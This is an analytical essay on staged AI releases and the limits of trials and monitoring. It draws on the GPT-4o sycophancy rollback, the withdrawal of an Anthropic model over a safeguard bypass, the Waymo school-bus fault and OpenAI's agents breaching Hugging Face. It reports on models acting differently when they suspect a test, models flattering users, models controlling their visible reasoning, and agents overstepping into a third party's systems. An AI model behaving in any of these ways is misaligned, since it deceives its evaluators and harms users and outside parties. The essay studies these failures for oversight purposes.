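Many security experts sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the research that Anthropic gave her. She concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work and no real bypass, as she explains in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories use such models in their work and had reason to want Fable 5 back. But outsiders can check their main claim, that other models could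 do the same things, and it agrees with Anthropic's tests.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

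Amazon's cloud business had been a Glasswing partner from the start, so the gated group included a company able to find the weakness that general release exposed within days. But during the nine weeks of gated use it had been using a different model for a different purpose, so the gated stage cannot fairly be said to have missed the weakness. A gated stage can test safeguards if the developer gives its members the finished product and asks them to attack it. Anthropic did something similar after the withdrawal, when it invited security researchers to submit ways around Fable 5's safeguards through the reporting service HackerOne. Such researchers are the best available substitute for the attackers whom vetting excludes, though unlike criminals they can stop once they have proved their point.

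The episode is weak evidence about how criminals would have behaved. Anthropic knew of no bypass that had led to harm when it switched Fable 5 off, but it had only three days of use to observe. The earlier gate gave maintainers time to fix flaws, whether or not the partners resembled later users, so the experts' case against the order does not show that the gate was pointless. In October Anthropic replaced the single gate with three tiers of access for security professionals.

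### Effects that need wide use

Releasing a version to a perfectly random 1% of customers would still miss some effects, such as users learning to game it, because those effects depend on how many other people use the same version.

Suppose the new waiver assistant accepts an invented story about a stolen wallet that the old version would have refused. Each customer who succeeds tells others, three of whom try it. In a random 1% canary, only one listener in 100 has the new version, so each success leads to an average of 0.03 more and the story soon stops spreading. If q is the share of customers on the new version, each success leads to an average of 3q more. As long as q is below a third, one discovery produces 1/(1 − 3q) successes on average.

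| Share on the new version | Further successes per success | Average total from one discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 100% | 3 | Over 1,000 after six rounds, and still growing |

Every trial step in the company's plan is below the threshold of one third, and after 25% the new version goes to everyone. The company would see a few odd requests for five weeks and then a great many. It could get an earlier warning by giving the new version to all the customers in one town, since people often share tips with friends who live nearby. But one town may not resemble the rest of the country, and comparing a few towns is less precise than comparing thousands of separate customers.

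Trouble can also come from many people following the same advice. Suppose the assistant sends refused customers to a debt charity that can answer 500 calls a day. A 1% canary might produce 50 calls a day, which the charity could handle. General release would produce 5,000, and nine callers in ten would get no answer. The problem would appear at the 25% step, with 1,250 calls, if somebody asked the charity. Similarly, about 50 partners and Anthropic were enough to reveal the overload on software maintainers, because so many of the reports went to the same few people.

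The company's reliance on the assistant grows more slowly. During a canary, the company still has staff who can decide waivers themselves. A year after general release, it may have moved them to other jobs, and the remaining supervisors may have stopped questioning the assistant's answers. A trial of a few weeks cannot show these changes, even if it includes every customer.

### Models that recognise a test

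A trial can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it has noticed the trial. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for such awareness using tools that translate parts of a model's internal activity into words. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested, usually without writing this down. Clear signs appeared in 7.6% of individual replies. In 465 records of real programming sessions, they appeared in only seven of about 2,700 replies, or 0.3%.

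To see whether the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, Anthropic suppressed the related internal activity in an early version and repeated the tests. Bad behaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little, and the model still behaved better than its predecessor. These results are fairly reassuring, although one of the two tools for detecting recognition was noisy and the tools often disagreed.

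How much a model's recognition of tests distorts the results depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of tests of every kind, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.71%, which is fairly close to the true rate. If it recognises 90% of the tests about serious matters, the measured rate for those tests is 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. Anthropic found especially high rates of recognition in some serious scenarios, such as those in which the model faced being shut down or had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes job.

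Anthropic had met this problem before, with Claude Haiku 4.5. It left out the full results of one group of tests, which invited the model to commit blackmail or attempt murder. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had so often remarked that the scenarios were tests.

Newer models seem to comment more often on being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic found this more often in Opus 4.8 than in Mythos Preview, although one set of tests showed the opposite. Anthropic's system card for the later Sonnet 5 reports a rate "significantly higher than in prior models". These findings cover only what models write, so they are not comparable with the 29%. A falling rate would not clearly be good news, since a model might detect a test without mentioning it. In September Anthropic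 reported that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Live stages reduce the problem because most of the requests are real, and the low rate in the programming sessions suggests that the model usually treats them as real. But early users also run tests. Anthropic mentions that customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests on it, and many people spend their first day with a new model looking for its mistakes. Early stages also tend to leave out the situations where misbehaviour would matter most. If the waiver assistant may decide only on fees under £20, the company learns little about how it would act if it could change customers' payment dates. When a serious request does arrive, the model may treat it as a test. Anthropic cautions that its 0.3% rate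 comes from ordinary programming and could be higher where more is at stake.

### The cases that reach a court

Judges also learn from a biased selection of cases, as Schauer argued, and so would the waiver company's appeal panel. The panel might miss some of the same people as the app canary, because a customer who had to write to the company in Polish may not manage an appeal in English.

Court appeals come mainly from people who think a decision has harmed them, while an early release of an AI system to app users or vetted partners over-represents people for whom the system works well.

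A developer can usually correct a biased sample more easily than a court can. The company has a list of its customers, so if it sees that nobody in the trial writes letters, it can add 1,000 customers who do within a week. A judge can read arguments from outside groups but cannot take up a dispute that nobody has brought.

This advantage disappears when the developer cannot safely admit the people missing from the early group, such as attackers, or when an effect appears only once everyone is using the system. In these cases a court has better evidence, though it comes late. By the time a cyclist contests her fine, the whole town has been living with the park rule, and her case may reveal the habits and tricks people have developed in response to it.

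## Whether the signals being watched show the harm

A developer can run a trial with enough of the right people and still approve a harmful version because nothing it measures shows the harm. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with the GPT-4o update that it soon rolled back. The users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI took that as evidence that the update was good.

### How a flattering model passed its review

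OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and checked the update. In the last stage of training, the score for each of the model's replies combined several weighted reward signals, such as whether the reply was correct, whether it was safe, and whether users liked replies of that sort.

This update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, recent data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people and encouraged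 their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI reviewed the model in four ways before releasing it.

| Review | What it looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reason to stop the launch |
| A/B test, a comparison of two versions on a small number of live users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between paired replies, how much people used it | Users seemed to like it |
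| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers found it slightly off |

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for an article that also appeared in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to the article, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

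The two accounts differ on what the testers said. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the Times's version, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Both may describe the same complaint, since an over-eager tone is one sign of flattery. In both accounts, the company knew of the doubts and launched anyway because users had responded well.

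Each review worked as OpenAI had designed it, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. The model did well at maths and coding. The safety tests looked mainly for malicious users, not for ordinary users seeking feedback on a bad business plan. The A/B test measured whether people liked the new version, and they did. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Only the testers' impressions pointed to the fault, and the company had not yet committed to stopping a launch on impressions alone.

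Willison (2025), commenting on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. This is easier to see in hindsight, because testers who spend days looking for oddities will probably feel uneasy about some harmless updates too, and OpenAI has not said how often they do. But OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind in the previous year, so a week's delay for each false alarm would have slowed it only slightly.

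After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release.
- It would sometimes offer an early version to volunteers willing to comment on it directly.
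- It would give hands-on testing more weight and improve its offline and A/B tests.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The first promise seems to have had some effect, or at least OpenAI now acts in line with it, as when it cancelled the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved.

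### Whether flattery has declined

OpenAI later trained its models with a reward signal aimed at sycophancy, as *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes in its references. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in real use were down from the latest GPT-4o by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The drop is large, but OpenAI chose the measure and had trained the model to do well on a similar one.

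Outside researchers have found less improvement across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more considerations for their position than against it. The average imbalance had risen slightly since 2024, by an amount that could easily be chance. Some developers may have improved their models, but the study shows no general decline in the imbalance.

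Simple tests give more favourable results. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophantic answers to a set of standard questions designed to tempt models into agreeing with the user, and concluded that recent models had outgrown the test. It also used ELEPHANT, a subtler test of how far a model supports the image that users want to have of themselves. ELEPHANT includes stories by people who asked an internet forum whether they had behaved badly and were judged to be in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing in five of ten such stories, which suggests a problem but is too small a sample to measure how common it is.

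Less agreement can also mean more evasion. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini and two competitors agreed with users much less often than GPT-3.5-era models, but gave neutral responses more often. All three newer models came out before April 2025, so OpenAI's later changes cannot explain the result. Developers have probably made crude flattery rarer, but I would not conclude from this evidence that subtler flattery is rarer too.

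### When approval trains a model and then promotes it

Suppose that users ask a chatbot about 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 are reckless. The old version supports the sound plans and five of the reckless ones, and warns against the other 15. The new version supports everything. If 80% of users press thumbs-up when the chatbot supports them and 40% do so when it warns them, the old version's approval rate is

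0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 40% = 74%,

and the new version's is 80%.

Training on thumbs-ups pushes a model towards the new version's behaviour, because every warning lowers the average score. If the company also judges the canary by thumbs-ups, it sees a gain of six points and widens the release, even though the number of reckless plans the chatbot supports has risen from five to 20. The canary release repeats the error made in training because it uses the same measure. A larger trial, a fair control group and a sequential test would only make the company more certain of the gain, which is real because users do like the new version better.

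A more suitable measure would reveal the fault with less data. The company needs about 850 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in approval, calculated with the formula for comparing two rates. If staff instead read 100 conversations from each version, they would find about five reckless plans supported by the old one and 20 by the new one, though people will disagree about whether some plans are reckless. The company also has to keep these judgments out of training, or they will stop being an independent check. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide than a button pressed seconds after a reply, but it too stops being an independent check if the company uses it both to train the model and to decide whether to release it more widely.

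Sycophancy can have sources other than user approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examined 13 versions of open models from five families and different stages of training. Even models that had only learned to predict text tended to go along with a claim in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent at that stage, but it appeared in every version that had been trained further. That training included imitating sample answers as well as learning from preferences, so the result does not show that approval alone produced the habit.

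### Picking the best of many candidates

Developers often train many versions and promote the one with the best score, as OpenAI did with HH. This adds a statistical problem, because the winner usually comes first partly by being good and partly because its score contains an error in its favour.

Suppose that the waiver company trains 20 versions of its assistant and scores each one on customer satisfaction. The versions' true quality varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the score for each contains a separate error that also has a standard deviation of one point. If both follow a bell curve, these are the average results for the winner, in points above the average candidate:

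| Number of candidates | Lead in the score | Real quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Half of the winner's lead is error, because quality and error contribute equally to the differences between scores. Choosing among more candidates still finds a better version on average, but also one with a larger error. If the error's standard deviation doubles to two points, the winner of 20 leads by about 4.2 points, of which only 0.8 is real quality. Its lead is larger than it was with the smaller error, although its quality is lower.

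How the company should respond depends on the kind of error. If the scores vary because some versions happened to get easier customers than others, retesting the winner on new customers will reduce its lead from 2.64 points to about 1.32. But if the error comes from customers rewarding flattery, new customers will reward it too, so the lead will stay at 2.64 and the second test will seem to confirm the first. The company will then have unintentionally selected for flattery by choosing among 20 versions, even if it never used customer ratings in training.

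### What each kind of monitoring can miss

After release, a developer can still look for harm that the trial's measures missed. The main tools are automated log review, user ratings, privacy-preserving summaries of use, and incident reports.

In automated review, another AI model reads the records and flags suspicious ones for people to check. It can cover far more conversations than staff could, but somebody has to tell it what to look for, and it will miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmfully flattering. A reviewing model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce 278 flags, of which fewer than a third are real. If staff save time by setting it to flag fewer replies, it will miss more of the harmful ones. AISI used one such monitor to look for models that cheat on tests, and adjusted it several times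 to reduce false alarms. It checked the monitor against cases of cheating that people had already found, and still treats the resulting counts as minimums.

A reviewing model also has access only to what is in the record. If a freelancer does not tell the waiver assistant that she is behind with her rent, the refusal may look correct.

User ratings come from the people affected, but most of them rate a reply before they know how things turned out. They also tend to rate the decision rather than the reasoning behind it. A customer who forgot to pay may give one star when the system correctly refuses to waive a late fee, and one who lied about a stolen wallet may give five stars when it waives the fee.

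To protect privacy, a developer can have software remove identifying details, summarise each conversation and group similar ones, so that staff see only descriptions of the larger groups. Anthropic described a tool of this kind, called Clio, in 2024. Such summaries can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for, such as a sudden growth in requests for personal advice. The summaries omit small groups because a description of a few people might identify them. The waiver assistant's date error affects about 70 customers a week after general release, so staff will never see it if a weekly summary leaves out groups smaller than 100. Even if the group were included, a description such as "customers asking for waivers after a hospital stay" would not show that the assistant had misread the letters.

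Incident reports can include what the logs leave out, such as what happened to a person afterwards. But that person has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and know where to report it. Where the law requires companies to report incidents, the duty may cover crashes but not dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody.

Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute warned that monitorability could decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in frontier models, some of them faster than AISI expected. The finding is mostly about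 agents that carry out long tasks. GPT-4o's flattery was visible in the logs, but OpenAI missed it because it was not measuring it. With a less monitorable agent, a developer could look for the right problem and still lack the evidence to detect it.

### Who complains

The side that loses in court knows it has lost. The freelancer also knows when the waiver assistant refuses her, even if she doesn't realise the refusal was a mistake. But if a chatbot encourages a man to stop speaking to his sister, he may be delighted with the advice. His sister receives a cold message and may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Neither is likely to complain to the developer.

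In March 2025, a month before the faulty update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to receive puzzling emails from people who were having wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. These people said that it understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which carries the Times article. The Times describes the emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some of its users. A count of satisfied customers would have included the people who sent them. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the Times as saying that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". A canary of the April update could not have measured that scale, because the earlier version already had the fault.

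The April update did draw complaints once everyone had it. Users posted its sillier compliments online, where readers who weren't being flattered could see how absurd they were. A model that flattered users a little less obviously might have stayed in use much longer.

### Waymo's cars and Austin's school buses

Outsiders can supply the missing complaints if they keep their own records. A school district in Texas did this for Waymo's driverless taxis.

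Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove past it. All cars with that release had the fault.

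The release was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's own monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. This was the earliest event that the company later traced to the fault. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the cause and wrote a fix. Waymo's internal signals therefore showed the problem, but only after the new software had reached most of the fleet.

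The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its investigation on 17 October, lists one media report about a car in Atlanta and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

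The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to check video from its 519 buses, all of which had cameras to record vehicles that passed illegally. The district's bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars, an officer says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the footage showed 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

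Waymo installed the fix in steps between 5 and 17 November. In the letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. All five happened before the installation was complete, so the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when the district's buses were running. Waymo disagreed about the risk and refused.

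A violation on 1 December was harder to excuse, because every car had the new software by then. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes a district official as saying the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which was a formal notice of the fix it had already installed and didn't require any car to go to a garage. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

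The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test in early December. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total in Austin was 24. The first 19 occurred over twelve and a half weeks, and the other five over about nine weeks that included holidays. The fix may well have reduced the rate, as Waymo maintained, but it had not ended the violations.

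At least one of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The district's cameras could record the car passing the bus, but the reason it did so was in Waymo's records.

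The district could press its case because it had video of every violation, had a strong interest in the children's safety and didn't need Waymo's permission to monitor the cars. The cars were also easy to identify as Waymo's, and the city mailed its citations to Waymo as the registered owner. A debt charity that kept a list of refused freelancers could do something similar for the waiver company's customers if the refusal letters mentioned the assistant. Few people who get advice from a chatbot have anything comparable.

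On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry was still under way on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

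Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete. If there had been ten incidents a month before the fix and five a month for eight months after it, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved.

Waymo also says that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief as saying that they safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. The comparison with human drivers could be true, since Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January case. Checking it would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human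 drivers in Austin each met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its figure in December 2025 (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

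## How long correction takes and what it cannot undo

Waymo took eight weeks after its first record of a car passing a stopped school bus to install a fix in every car, and the cars kept driving during that time.

The case for staged release depends on corrections coming in time and undoing the damage. Correction takes time because people have to notice the fault and decide what to do about it, and engineers then have to restore the old version or install a better one. A small release limits how many people the fault can harm each day until then. But it also leaves fewer people to complain, so the fault takes longer to notice.

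### The harm before and after the alarm

Suppose the waiver company raises an alarm once k customers report the same kind of wrongful refusal, then needs D days to decide on a rollback and carry it out. The assistant handles V requests a day, and a share f of them goes to the new version. That version gets a share h of its decisions wrong, and a share r of the affected customers report the mistake.

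The new version makes V·f·h wrong decisions a day. Customers report V·f·h·r of them, so the alarm comes after about k/(V·f·h·r) days. By then the number of wrong decisions is

V·f·h × k/(V·f·h·r) = k/r.

Another V·f·h·D follow while the company decides and restores, so the total is about

k/r + V·f·h·D.

The size of the canary, f, has dropped out of the first term. If one wronged customer in 100 reports the mistake, it takes about 5,000 wrong decisions to produce 50 reports, whether that happens in half a day or over two months. A smaller canary reduces only the harm done after the alarm. These are the results for V = 1,000,000, h = 1%, r = 1%, k = 50 and D = 2:

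| Share on the new version | Days to the alarm | Wrong decisions before it | Wrong decisions after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 |
| 5% | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 25% | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The 1% canary does about a fifth of the harm of a full release, but only if the company holds it at 1% for 50 days. The company's plan allows one week, which produces about seven reports. The week at 5% produces another 35, so the alarm comes about eight hours into the 25% stage. The total is about 10,000 wrong decisions, nearly twice as many as if the company had stayed at 1%. If staff start a new count at each stage, the alarm comes two days into the 25% stage and the total is about 14,000.

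A week-long stage would need about 7% of requests to trigger the alarm by itself, and there would be about 6,400 wrong decisions in total. But the company cannot reliably choose the share this way, because it does not know the error rate before the trial. If only 0.1% of decisions were wrong, the same stage would have to last ten weeks.

The reporting rate is easier to change. Suppose every refusal included a button to request human review, and one wronged customer in ten pressed it. The 1% canary would then trigger the alarm in five days, after 500 wrong decisions instead of 5,000. Staff can also look for mistakes themselves. If they read 1,000 of the canary's decisions a day and recognise every error, they will find about ten, while customers reporting at the original rate will flag one.

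### Late reports and ordinary complaints

The formula assumes that customers report a mistake on the day it happens. A freelancer may not realise she has paid a fee she didn't owe until she does her accounts. If reports arrive L days late, the new version keeps running for those days too, and the total becomes

k/r + V·f·h·(L + D).

With a delay of 30 days, a full release makes 325,000 wrong decisions and a canary held at 1% makes 8,200. Delay is therefore a strong reason to keep the first stage small, provided that the stage lasts longer than the delay. The company's three trial stages last four weeks in total, so nearly everyone would have the new version before the first report arrived, and the plan would produce more than 200,000 wrong decisions.

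The formula also holds only if staff can tell these reports from ordinary complaints. Suppose they can't, and that 1% of all requests lead to some complaint anyway. The fault then raises the complaint rate from 1% to 1.01%. Even if the company knows the normal rate exactly, the excess reaches three standard deviations only after about nine million decisions, of which 90,000 are wrong. That takes nine days at full release and 900 days at 1% release. The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/r², so doubling the reporting rate cuts it to a quarter. Sorting complaints by type before counting them also helps, because it removes most of the ordinary ones.

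Finally, the company could shorten D from two days by sending all requests back to the old version as soon as the alarm sounds and investigating afterwards. A false alarm would then interrupt the trial for a day or two, while at full release each extra day of discussion means 10,000 more wrong decisions, twice as many as were needed to raise the alarm.

### Three real delays

| Fault | Noticing | Deciding | Restoring |
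|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 to 27 April 2025 | The same day | Partial fix that night, full rollback 28 to 29 April |
| Misrouted requests to Claude | 5 August to late August 2025 | Until 4 September, including the search for a cause | 4 to 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 10 to 19 July 2026, after signs in May and June | The same day | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |

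OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had used measures that rewarded flattery, so the company noticed the problem only after general release. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday and watched the early results for two days. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It started the full rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable. Five days is fast, and the large number of users probably helped, as the formula would suggest, but it also meant that many people encountered the fault before OpenAI identified it.

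Anthropic took much longer to notice three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how, on 5 August, 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, began going to servers set up for very long inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

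The fault in effect ran as a 0.8% canary for 24 days without raising an alarm, and then somebody unaware of it widened it as much as twentyfold. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from normal fluctuations. Two more faults arrived on 25 and 26 August with different symptoms, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, which made the reports look even less like the result of a single cause.

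Anthropic normally tries changes on small canary groups, and it had run its usual tests, but they missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September and Amazon's cloud until 18 September. By then, about 30% of the people who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had had at least one message misrouted, even though only a small share of requests was affected.

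A similar delay occurred the following spring. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code does by default on 4 March, to make it respond faster. Users soon said it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find and change, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. It spent most of those 34 days deciding what to do after users complained. Anthropic took 15 days to fix a separate bug that made Claude forgetful, and four to withdraw an instruction to write more briefly. It has since promised gradual rollouts and a period of observation for any change that might make the model less capable.

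The third timeline involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents breached its systems between 10 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

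OpenAI had had earlier chances to stop. One of its teams saw signs of the behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 13 days before the breach began, and that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. The detection lag was nine days if measured to the point when OpenAI understood what was happening, but people had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Those who saw the signs in May did not have the same information as those who handled a related security incident in early July.

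OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new alarm system in which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the formula's terms, k is one and the time for deciding is half an hour. Staff who are still unsure after that time are now expected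 to pause, whereas on 27 June they could let the test continue because they saw no reason to stop it.

This monitoring takes a lot of computing power, about 20% as much as the activity being monitored, by OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI believes that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved the monitoring knowing what had happened, and a different failure may be harder to catch. People still have to do the pausing, although OpenAI wants to automate it for severe cases.

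A canary release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI had no plan to release it. Agents this capable can cause harm as early as a company's internal tests.

### What a rollback leaves in place

Lonkar points out that restoring an agent's earlier configuration cannot undo irreversible actions the agent has already taken in the outside world. The breach of Hugging Face was already several days old when OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July.

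Some mistakes are easy to correct. If the waiver company discovers that it has wrongly charged 25,000 customers £20 each, it can run all the refusals in its log through a corrected version and refund £500,000. It can even repay customers who never complained, which a panel that only hears appeals could not do. But the refund won't cover the freelancer's other losses, such as the bank charge she paid because the fee took her into overdraft.

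Rolling back a model cannot undo what people have already done on its advice. Judging by the daily rates before and after, people sent ChatGPT several billion messages while the flattering version was in use. If one reply in a million led somebody to leave a job or stop taking a medicine, thousands of people would have done so. OpenAI's rollback also left the earlier version's milder flattery in place.

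If a developer has published a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, D never ends for the copies people have downloaded. Users may also modify their copies. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that a decision to share weights should account for how a hostile user could modify the model, for example by training it further.

Other harms develop so slowly that a normal trial ends before they appear. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would not have shown what it did to people's minds over decades of wide use. Wentworth suggests that a technology could make people less intelligent or more aggressive without anyone connecting the change to its cause. An AI system might gradually weaken a skill that people stop practising, for example. If such a harm takes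 two years to show, L is 730 days. At the waiver assistant's rates, even a permanent 1% canary would cause the harm 73,000 times before the first report.

Some people did foresee the danger of leaded petrol, so its history is less simple than the example suggests. Public-health scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned against it in 1925, after refinery workers had died of lead poisoning, but sales continued for most of the century. Better measurement would have helped, but much of the delay was time spent deciding what to do.

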